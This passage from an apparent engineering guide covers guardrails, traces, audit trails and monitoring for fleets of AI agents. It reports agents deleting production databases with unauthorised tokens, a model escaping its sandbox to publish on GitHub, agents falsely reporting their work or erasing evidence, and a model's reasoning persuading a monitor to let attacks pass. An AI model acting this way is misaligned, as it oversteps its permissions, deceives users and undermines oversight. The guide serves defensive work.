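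Some services hold an agent's changes until someone confirms them. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026), a user of the cloud hosting company Railway, complained that its agent had erased his database. An automated reply said that his screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded" and that Railway had therefore never applied it.

With delayed deletion, the service hides the data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period. The agent must not be able to shorten this period, and someone should get a message when it starts, or it may end unnoticed.

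Backups are the last resort. A backup that the agent's credentials can delete may disappear along with the original. Keeping backups in a separate account that no agent can log in to prevents this. Even after a restore, anything written since the last backup is lost.

None of these methods can take back a secret that an agent has published or an e-mail that someone has read. A short delay before sending helps with e-mail, but a disclosure generally has to be prevented.

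### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* dates the incident to 18 July. Fortune (2025) reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

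The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. An agent's statement about what it has done, or whether anyone can undo it, needs checking like any other model output.

The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. A fixed rule in Replit's database tool that blocked writes to production during a freeze would have prevented the deletion. Giving the agent access only to a separate development database would also have prevented it. Replit later separated the development and production databases and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan.

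PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem while working in the staging environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The call took nine seconds and also deleted the backups, which were stored in the same volume.

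Railway confirms the deletion and the use of the token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that deletions through its API took effect immediately, while deletions through its website had a 48-hour waiting period. According to the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer had lost a volume through the same API on 13 April.

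Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane says it didn't, while Abdelwahab says it did but that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Both accept that this token gave far more access than the job needed.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

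Crane says that both Cursor's prompt and PocketOS's own rules for the agent warned against destructive actions, and he concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". The other checks would have done better, to different degrees:

- A fixed rule on a database tool would have missed the deletion, because the agent sent the request from the command line.
- An egress rule that blocked Railway's interface would have stopped it, if the agent's task didn't require that interface.
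- A classifier like Anthropic's would have had two chances, since its examples of actions to block include searching for other credentials after a login error. It might still have missed both.
- A person asked to approve the command would have had to notice the word `volumeDelete` in a long line of text.
- Delayed deletion would have let the command run, but PocketOS could have undone it.

Delayed deletion is the most dependable of these because it doesn't require anyone to foresee how the agent will act. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the company now delays deletion of volumes through its API. Railway also delays deleting backups.

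### Can fixed rules cover open-ended work?

The programmer Simon Willison distrusts AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature", and wants coding agents to run in a strong sandbox by default. At the classifier's miss rate of 5.7 per cent, an attacker who makes 12 independent attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one past it. Repeated attempts are seldom independent, but a fleet with 10,000 sessions a day gives attackers many chances to try.

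Willison also pointed out that auto mode's defaults let agents install the packages a project lists, so they would not have protected against that morning's harmful LiteLLM release. A system of fixed rules with the same exception would have the same gap, because the gap is in the written policy.

The case for classifiers is that nobody can list in advance everything a shell command might do. Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which restricts very little. Anthropic's staff evidently trust classifiers. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes them as saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

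*CT0* (2026) tested both approaches in a small trial on AgentDojo. A fixed text pattern, which is a crude kind of rule, stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. The better of two model-based guards let 2 attacks through and hardly affected ordinary work, with 22 of 32 tasks completed instead of 23. The other let 4 attacks through and cut that to 13, so a model-based guard can also disrupt ordinary work.

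Each side is mostly right about the work it has in mind. The best results for fixed rules come from airline bookings and bank payments, where the agent has a limited set of tools with clear arguments and someone has already written the policy. Classifiers were developed for coding agents with a shell, where a fixed rule either allows a very wide range of commands or constantly blocks the agent's work.

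A platform team can choose the type of check for each tool, and it can also change which tools the agent has. If agents can reach production databases only through `run_sql`, and not from the shell, a fixed rule covers the most dangerous actions and the classifier only has to check the rest. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

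## Records: traces, session logs and audit trails

Guardrails let most actions through, and some of those turn out to be mistakes. Suppose Maya's coding agent deletes a branch of repository A that she wanted to keep. One engineer may want to find the step where the session went wrong, another may want to rebuild the session up to that step, and Maya's manager may ask who authorised the deletion. Each needs a different record, although people tend to call all three records "the logs".

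| Record | Purpose | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Find out why a session was slow, expensive or wrong | Timed steps, for all sessions or only a sample |
| Session log | Rebuild a session | Every event, in order |
| Audit trail | Establish who did what, and on whose authority | Every consequential action, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed |

A trace is the timed record of one piece of work, and a span is one step in it. A platform can discard 99 per cent of its traces and still learn why sessions are slow, but a new harness needs a session's log to resume that session after a failure. Letting engineers edit traces does little harm, but an engineer who can edit the audit trail can hide their own actions. The same event often belongs in all three records, so every entry should include the session number.

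### Spans for agents, models and tools

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and other measurements, so that software from different makers can send them to the same tools. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to spans and to their attributes, the labelled values attached to each span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers runs of an agent, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls. A fleet mostly needs these operations:

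| Operation | Span name | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | The operation and the agent's name | The agent's name, ID and version, and the conversation's ID |
| `chat` | The operation and the model's name | Provider, model requested, model that answered, tokens in and out, tokens read from cache |
| `execute_tool` | The operation and the tool's name | The tool's name and the call's ID |

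Here is the span tree for a one-minute session in which the coding agent fixes a bug and starts a sub-agent to find the faulty function:

```
invoke_agent coding-agent             60 s
├── chat model-a                       6 s   10,000 input tokens
├── execute_tool start_subagent       10 s
│   └── invoke_agent search-agent     10 s
│       ├── chat model-b               5 s    4,000 input tokens
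│       ├── execute_tool search_code   1 s
│       └── chat model-b               4 s    6,000 input tokens
├── chat model-a                       5 s   12,000 input tokens
├── execute_tool edit_file             1 s
├── chat model-a                       4 s   14,000 input tokens
├── execute_tool run_tests            30 s
└── chat model-a                       4 s   16,000 input tokens
```

The tests took up half the session's time, so a faster model would help less than faster tests. The session processed 62,000 input tokens, 10,000 of them in the sub-agent. Under the conventions, the input count already includes tokens read from cache, so adding the cached token count to it counts those tokens twice.

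Each span stores the ID of its parent, and viewers build the tree from these IDs. If the sub-agent runs on another machine, the harness must send the trace ID with the request. Otherwise the sub-agent's spans form a separate trace, and ten seconds of the main trace are unexplained.

The standard attributes identify the agent but not the user it acts for. To build an audit trail from the same data, a platform has to add Maya's name to each tool call, along with the rule or person that approved the call.

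### A standard that is still changing

Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, the conventions still had "Development" status and the repository had no official release.

Names have changed between versions. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 changed the naming of tool spans. A dashboard that filters on an old name goes blank after an upgrade. To avoid this, OpenTelemetry recommends that existing software keep its old names unless the operator opts in to the new ones, but a fleet with several harnesses may then produce two sets of names. Names also differ between guides. The example in Sentry's *AI agent observability* has a similar tree, with a second agent inside a tool call,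 but labels model calls `gen_ai.request` instead of `chat`.

Support for OpenTelemetry is growing. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to Managed Agents and its other interfaces in October, as a public beta. But adding support to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project is testing whether agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing their plans and code.

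A platform team can reduce the disruption by sending all traces through a collector, a program that receives them, translates the names and forwards the result. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes such a set-up. When the collector handles the translation in one place, an unfinished standard is still better than a private format, which every new tool would need its own code to read.

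### How much to store

By default, the conventions leave out the text of prompts and outputs. If an operator turns it on, the span for each model call includes the chat history sent to the model. Since the harness resends the history every time, the platform then stores the same text again and again. At about 4 bytes a token, the example fleet would store

29.5 billion tokens × 4 bytes = 118 GB a day.

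Storing each piece of text only once takes much less:

1.08 billion tokens × 4 bytes = 4.3 GB a day.

Over a year, that is 43 terabytes compared with 1.6. Compression would close part of the gap, because the repeated text is identical.

The session log numbers each event, and the span for a model call lists the numbers of the events that made up its prompt, so the log only has to store new content. When the harness shortens the history, the log must also record the text that replaced the older events, or nobody can rebuild the later prompts.

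Spans without content take little space. A session with 50 model calls and 50 tool calls has 101 spans, including one for the agent itself, so the fleet produces about a million spans a day. At an assumed 1 kilobyte each, that is about 1 GB a day. The platform can therefore keep the timing, token counts and tool names for every session, however much content it stores.

### Choosing which sessions to keep

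Companies that host traces often charge by volume, so many teams keep only a random sample. If an unwanted behaviour occurs in ten sessions and the platform keeps 1 per cent of sessions, the chance of missing it entirely is

0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, or about 90 per cent.

The platform would have to keep about 26 per cent of all sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of keeping at least one of the ten.

The sampler often decides whether to keep a trace as soon as the trace begins. OpenTelemetry lists attributes that should be available at that moment, such as the operation, provider and model, but none indicates whether the session will go wrong. Tail sampling postpones the decision until the session has ended. The platform might then keep every session that had a blocked call, ended in an error or cost more than twice the usual amount, plus 1 per cent of the rest.

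Meanwhile the platform has to hold the unfinished sessions. In the example fleet these take up little space, since 500 complete sessions contain about 216 MB of new content. But the collector must wait over an hour for a session to finish, compared with seconds for an ordinary web request, and a crash during the wait can lose every session it holds.

Tail sampling also depends on someone anticipating the problem. If ten sessions copy a customer's file to the wrong folder without an error or a blocked call, they fall into the group sampled at 1 per cent, and the platform again has a 90 per cent chance of keeping none of them. At 4.3 GB a day, saving storage is a poor reason for this fleet to take that risk, and protecting privacy is a better one.

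### Records from outside the agent's program

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe logging at the application level, which means inside the agent's own program. Their Python package wraps each public method of the agent, so that a call produces one entry when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. It keeps three kinds of record:

- Operational: method calls, their results and how long they took.
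- Cognitive: prompts, outputs and any reasoning that the model marks as such.
- Contextual: web requests, database queries and other contact with outside systems.

Developers don't have to rewrite the agent to use it. AlSayyad and colleagues claim low overhead but report no measurements.

A logging failure in AgentTrace never stops the agent. That is sensible for debugging but wrong for an audit trail. Hartman's credential broker, by contrast, issues no credentials when it can't write to its log. AgentTrace also covers only the program it runs in. If the agent starts a shell script, AgentTrace can record the command but not the files the script opens or the connections it makes. Code that takes over the agent's program could also switch off the logging.

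The operating system can record what AgentTrace misses. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel. It reads the model's prompts and replies as they pass through the encryption library, and separately records processes, files and network connections. It links an action to a model reply using three clues: whether the agent's process or one of its descendants took the action, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether it used a file name, address or command from the reply.

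These clues fail if the agent schedules a job for an hour later, because the system's scheduler starts the job, possibly after the agent has exited. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches a label to every file the agent writes and passes it on to any process that later opens the file. In two case studies, these labels linked delayed actions to the model interactions behind them. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often a label gets lost or spreads to unrelated work.

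They also tested AgentSight on their own machine, using similar tasks:

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The percentages are extra running time, averaged over three runs in the original test and five in the later one. Agents take a different number of steps each time, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. Even 8 per cent adds only about five minutes to an hour-long session.

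Both tools need adapting to a platform that keeps the harness outside the sandbox. Such a platform already has the prompts and replies and lacks only the system records. But gVisor and microVMs handle most of the sandbox's system calls themselves, so a recorder in the host's kernel misses them. A recorder inside a microVM would catch them, but an agent with administrator rights could turn it off. The egress and credential proxies run outside the sandbox, so their logs survive whatever happens inside it.

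*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) provides evidence that keeping independent records of agents' actions is worthwhile. The researchers placed a file in the agents' workspace that left a marker when it ran. In one trial, GLM-5.3 reported that the file had never run, although the audit log recorded 19 executions. GPT-5.6-luna deleted the marker in one trial and overwrote it with a summary of its task in another. The file-system logs still held evidence of the earlier execution.

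### Detecting changes to the log

Keeping the log outside the sandbox prevents the agent from editing it, but an administrator still can, as can anyone who steals an administrator's login. A hash chain makes most such edits detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string, and in practice any change to the text gives a different string. Each log entry stores a hash of its own content and the previous hash:

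hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

To hide a change to entry 400, someone would have to recompute its hash and every later one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first mismatch.

An attacker who controls the whole log can still rewrite it and recompute all the hashes, or cut off the most recent entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, therefore signs the latest hash at intervals or sends it to a separate trusted service. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests saving the hash in storage that can't be overwritten. The example fleet makes about six tool calls a second, so if its platform sends out a hash every minute, an attacker could tamper with at most the last 350 or so entries without causing a mismatch.

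Some projects publish the hashes on a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that ordinary observability platforms "assume a cooperative operator". This is a fair concern when outsiders must rely on a company's records about itself. Within one organisation, a separate account that the fleet's administrators can't log in to should be enough. *AUDITA* (2026) mentions an IETF draft of a common format for hash-chained agent records.

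A hash chain protects entries only after the platform has written them. If the harness never reports a tool call, the chain is still valid without that entry. To find missing entries, a team can compare the audit trail with the services' own logs, as Hartman suggests for a credential broker.

### What agents write about their own work

Most users never open a trace and instead read the message the agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the tool calls in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. This isn't a fault in itself, because a summary should be short, but the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader couldn't use it to tell which sessions had problems.

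Many messages also contain errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection and found that 37 per cent contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of cases where users had challenged an agent and it had admitted the problem, the most common fault was overstating success.

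In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review. Each set fit in the model's context window. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as reading the file. In 80 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file.

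A platform can show a few facts from the session log beside the agent's message, such as which files the agent changed and whether the tests ran. If the agent claims that all tests passed but the log contains no test run, the user can spot the problem without reading the trace.

Stated reasoning needs the same caution. An agent may write that it will only read a settings file and then overwrite it. An investigator should establish what happened from the tool calls and treat the reasoning as a clue to why. The reasoning may reveal little, because only 11.5 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions contained any, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests summaries of longer text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. The plan and the message can therefore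 agree even when both are wrong about what the agent did.

### Secrets and personal data in the log

OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and outputs are likely to contain personal data. A log that stores them in full also stores whatever the agents read, including salaries, customers' e-mails and any key that a failing command prints. Anyone who can search the log can look up salaries without access to payroll.

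Redaction removes such material, and in Honeycomb's set-up the collector does this before it exports the traces. A credential proxy can search for the exact secrets it manages, and pattern matching can catch card numbers and common types of key, but neither will catch a sentence about an employee's illness.

Redaction also conflicts with the need for a complete session log, because a harness that resumes a session from a redacted log sends the model a different prompt. If the redacted text was a customer's address, the agent may be unable to finish the task. One solution is to keep an encrypted, complete log until the session ends and any retry period has passed, and to use a redacted copy for everything else.

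Deleting old content would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the content and including only a hash of it in the chain. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content, keeps the entry and records the erasure. Someone could still work out a short value, such as a salary, by hashing every plausible number and comparing the results with the stored hash. Adding a random value to the content before hashing, and erasing that value along with the content, prevents this.

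### How long to keep full content

The argument for keeping all records is that nobody knows in advance which ones an investigator will need. When Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations, it found an incident from about three months earlier. A 30-day retention limit would have destroyed the evidence.

The argument against keeping complete records is that people tell agents things they wouldn't put in a shared document. A complete archive attracts attackers, and managers may be tempted to use it to watch their staff. The EU's data protection law also requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it.

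How much content to keep, and for how long, depends on what data the agents handle. Cybersecurity evaluations contain little personal data, so keeping their full content is easy to justify, while a customer-service fleet needs heavier redaction and earlier deletion. For the example fleet's coding agents, six months of encrypted content seems reasonable and takes about 790 GB. Staff should have to give a reason before opening this content, and the audit trail should record that they did. Spans without content can be kept longer.

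The EU's AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, according to Grepture, a software vendor. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but most coding agents would not. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.

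These duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the dates are fixed. The European Commission had wanted them to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but the Council and Parliament refused.

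Article 12 doesn't require organisations to store full prompts. Its only detailed list of what logs must contain applies to certain biometric identification systems. *Agent Flight Recorder* points out that the article doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection either.

An organisation that rents its agent platform should check how long the provider keeps logs. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) examined one commercial platform, Agentverse, in early 2026. The platform kept logs only for a rolling window and offered no way to search them. A customer who needed six months of records would have had to keep fetching the latest entries and storing them elsewhere.

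## Monitoring: finding unexpected behaviour in a run and across a fleet

Even with complete logs, nobody can read 10,000 sessions a day, so monitors check them first, during a session or after it, and raise alerts about unexpected behaviour. People use "unexpected" to mean three different things.

### Three meanings of "unexpected"

An agent's behaviour can be unlike its past behaviour, against a stated rule, or against what the user wanted. The deletion of PocketOS's database was probably all three, but each can occur alone:

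| Example | Unlike the past | Against a rule | Against the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya asks the agent to convert a whole project to another programming language, and it makes 600 tool calls instead of 50 | Yes | No | No |
| Agents publish small documentation fixes without the review that company policy requires, as they have for months, and users are happy with the results | No | Yes | No |
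| A patient asks an agent to keep an appointment until it has confirmed a new one, but the agent cancels first and then finds no free slot | No | No | Yes |

The appointment example comes from Wang and colleagues. Cancelling appointments is part of the agent's ordinary work. If the clinic has no rule about the order, only the patient's request makes the cancellation wrong. Every tool call returns a success code, so nothing in the log looks like an error.

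A comparison with past sessions would flag only Maya's conversion. A rule would catch the unreviewed fixes. A monitor has to read the patient's request to catch the cancelled appointment.

### Rules, baselines and models that read

A rule on events checks log entries as they arrive. For example, it might raise an alert when a session uses a canary credential, tries to reach a blocked host three times or keeps repeating a failing command. Repetition is hard to define because a stuck agent may reword the same search each time. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a method that looks for repeated patterns of calls and compares the meaning of their contents.

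Rules are cheap to run and easy to explain, but they catch only behaviour that someone anticipated. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared rules with models on security logs from ordinary computers. The rule-based tool Wazuh found 16 of 51 anomalous scenarios, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, found 45. Wazuh raised only one false alarm. The logs didn't come from agents, so the gap may differ in a fleet of agents.

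A statistical baseline describes what sessions of one kind normally look like. The platform collects a few weeks of sessions, works out the usual range of tool calls, failures and new destinations, and flags sessions outside it. Suppose 99.5 per cent of sessions make fewer than 140 tool calls. An alert at 140 then flags about 50 of the example fleet's sessions a day, whether or not anything is wrong. The team also needs to rebuild the baseline when it changes the model or the prompt.

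New tools cause a related problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector input that counts a session's calls to each tool that appeared in the training data. A session that uses only new tools therefore produces the same input as a session with no calls. This could easily happen in a fleet whose MCP servers change their tools.

Behaviour alone also can't show whether someone authorised it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, compared an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and had the same pattern of connections. Only the remote service differed, so a rule based only on behaviour had to flag both or neither. A monitor therefore also needs identity and policy data.

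In the third method, a model reads the trajectory and compares it with the user's request and any rules that apply. The model can catch the cancelled appointment if the platform gives it the request. Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of each exercise.

### Research on faulty trajectories

For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 63,484 agent trajectories, half of them faulty. To make the faulty ones, they took successful trajectories from 13 tasks, including programming and web browsing, altered one step in each, and had a language model continue from the error. In some of the resulting trajectories, the agent failed the task. In others, it wasted steps or carried on when the task was impossible or already finished.

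They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the faults. On trajectories it hadn't seen, its recall (the share of faulty trajectories it caught) was 82 per cent, and its precision (the share of its alerts that were correct) was 83 per cent. It scored 54 per cent on identifying the faulty step, which a platform could use to return the session to the point just before the error. Without the training, the same model had a recall of 69 per cent and scored under 6 per cent on identifying the step. Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are poor at this, but they compared only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and current frontier models might do much better.

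In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a much smaller model on 5,752 normal trajectories. The model learns which steps suit a task and which orders of steps are plausible. The main test used 1,000 normal trajectories and 836 faulty ones, which GPT-5 had made by inserting wrong steps. Recall was 91 per cent and precision 94 per cent. Standard statistical detectors did far worse because they averaged all the steps together, which hid the few bad ones. On two outside collections of attacks and failures, Trajectory Guard caught 86 and 92 per cent, but those collections contained no normal trajectories, so these tests did not measure false alarms.

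Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with 557 to 735 for general models called over the internet. This speed matters little to the example fleet, whose agents make a tool call about every 80 seconds. Its weakness on long sessions matters more, because the fleet's sessions have 50 tool calls. Its combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.96 for trajectories of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 for those of 11 or more.

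Both studies relied mainly on faults that a model had inserted. An agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot, particularly when it gives plausible reasons for them.

### When each step looks acceptable

OpenAI ran into such mistakes with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, while this one often kept trying.

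In one case, the model was told to post the results of a public benchmark only to Slack. The benchmark's own instructions asked participants to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. After about an hour, it got past the sandbox's restrictions and published its code on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and got around a check that had blocked it. OpenAI concluded that a sequence of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, even if each step looks acceptable on its own.

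OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. One miss was a command to stop every process that the model was allowed to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, but the attempt might have deserved a higher severity rating. In another miss, the model logged in to other machines under its owner's name without a good reason, and tried to log in to some belonging to colleagues.

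OpenAI published no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of replayed sessions, and the replays weren't exact repeats because the model can act differently each time. The account is good evidence that checking single actions is not enough, but another platform can't use it to predict how well a trajectory monitor will work. After these changes, OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed, which is reassuring only to the extent that its monitoring would have detected any.

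### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 10 of the example fleet's 10,000 daily sessions are bad. A monitor detects 95 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal ones:

True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alerts: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9, or about 100

About 9 per cent of the alerts are true. On a test set with equal numbers of bad and normal sessions, 99 per cent of the same monitor's alerts would be true. Precision measured on such a set is therefore a poor guide to precision in a fleet where bad sessions are rare.

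The false-alarm rates below are estimates based on the precision and recall reported in the two studies. Gemini Flash 1.5 is one of the general models Advani tested on the same data as Trajectory Guard.

| Detector | Faulty trajectories caught | Normal trajectories flagged | False alerts a day in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 82% | About 17% | About 1,700 |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | About 5% | About 500 |
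| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 98% | About 6% | About 600 |

TrajAD was tested on different data from the other detectors, so the table doesn't show which detector is best. With 10 bad sessions a day, only about 1 in 200 of TrajAD's alerts would be correct.

A monitor that judges each tool call separately has more chances to be wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per call, it raises

500,000 × 0.001 = 500 false alarms a day.

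If these fall independently, the share of normal sessions with at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049, or about 5 per cent.

A rate of 0.1 per cent per call is therefore considerably worse than 1 per cent per session, so a team comparing products should check whether each seller quotes its rate per call or per session.

Checking 110 alerts a day at five minutes each takes about nine hours, which two people could manage. With several hundred alerts a day, reviewers may start to dismiss them without looking properly. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that if alerts go directly to users, each false one interrupts somebody who did nothing wrong.

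A second, slower check can reduce the number of alerts people have to review. If it keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, people receive about nine true alerts and five false ones a day. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### When the monitor accepts the agent's explanation

A model that reads an agent's reasoning may be persuaded by it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports how existing monitors would have handled three incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during evaluations. The monitors included auto mode, the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions before they run, and an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. The offline monitor consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with a prompt, followed by a second filter.

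| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result of the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed, with about 1% of actions flagged |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught, with about 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the offline monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

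Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor worse. The monitor caught the research model's incident because the model's reasoning eventually described the harm. It would probably have missed the incident from the tool calls alone. A platform could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and review a session if either version flags it. That would roughly double the cost of monitoring and add some false alarms.

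Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors, which block attempts to escape a sandbox, catch these behaviours reliably. Anthropic built the monitors after discovering the incidents, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would catch a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

### What only a fleet-wide view shows

A platform can detect some problems only by comparing sessions. An agent that contacts an unfamiliar host is usually reading documentation. If 40 sessions contact the same unfamiliar host within an hour, they may have installed the same harmful package or read the same injected instruction. To find these cases, the platform can list every host that first appeared in the past day and count the sessions that contacted each one. The cause may still be harmless, such as a popular library that has moved its website.

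A spreading failure is also easier to see in fleet totals. Suppose each session calls `run_sql` five times, and a faulty update raises the tool's failure rate from 1 to 3 per cent. The chance of any failure in one session rises from 5 to 14 per cent, so a failure in one session is weak evidence of a faulty update. Across the fleet, failures rise from 500 to 1,500 a day. Grouping them by tool, model and prompt version helps locate the cause. If the later failures come from agents that used an earlier agent's output, the fault is passing between agents.

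Separate monitoring systems can hide these patterns. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a company whose general support agents and account management agents each have their own monitoring. Account management sends 7 per cent of its cases back to general support, its normal rate, and each team reports no problems. If the two groups were sending some customers back and forth repeatedly, neither team's figures would show it.

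Agents may also communicate when they shouldn't. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests watching their results, such as suspiciously stable bids, and the channels they could use, including messages, tool-call arguments and notes saved to memory. On shared services such as package stores, a monitor can flag any file that one session wrote and another read when no task required it.

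Somebody also has to act on the alert. US Congress member Casar (2026) writes in a letter that OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May, before the July attack on Hugging Face, but that nobody escalated it.

A team can investigate a pattern by starting with totals and moving to individual sessions. *Insights Generator* (2026) has an agent do this in three stages. The agent calculates statistics over all traces, examines 50 to 100 of them more closely, and repeats the comparison with different samples. It is instructed not to draw general conclusions from a comparison of fewer than 20 traces.

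### Why mistakes come together

Agents built on the same model tend to fail in the same way. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for their fictional target. Anthropic found no coordination between the agents, but the runs shared a model, a task and a misconfigured network.

An average can therefore be misleading. An average of ten bad sessions a day might mean about ten every day, or none for 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth. A small team that reviews alerts steadily can handle the first pattern, but the second requires a way to stop many sessions at once.

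A monitor can also miss many bad sessions for the same reason. If it misses 5 per cent of bad sessions and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all of ten bad sessions is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If all ten contain the same mistake with the same convincing explanation, the chance could be close to 5 per cent. Adding a second model as a monitor may help less than expected, especially if it comes from the same developer. A rule that checks network connections against a list of permitted hosts is a useful addition because the agent's explanations can't affect it.

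### Sessions that nobody monitored

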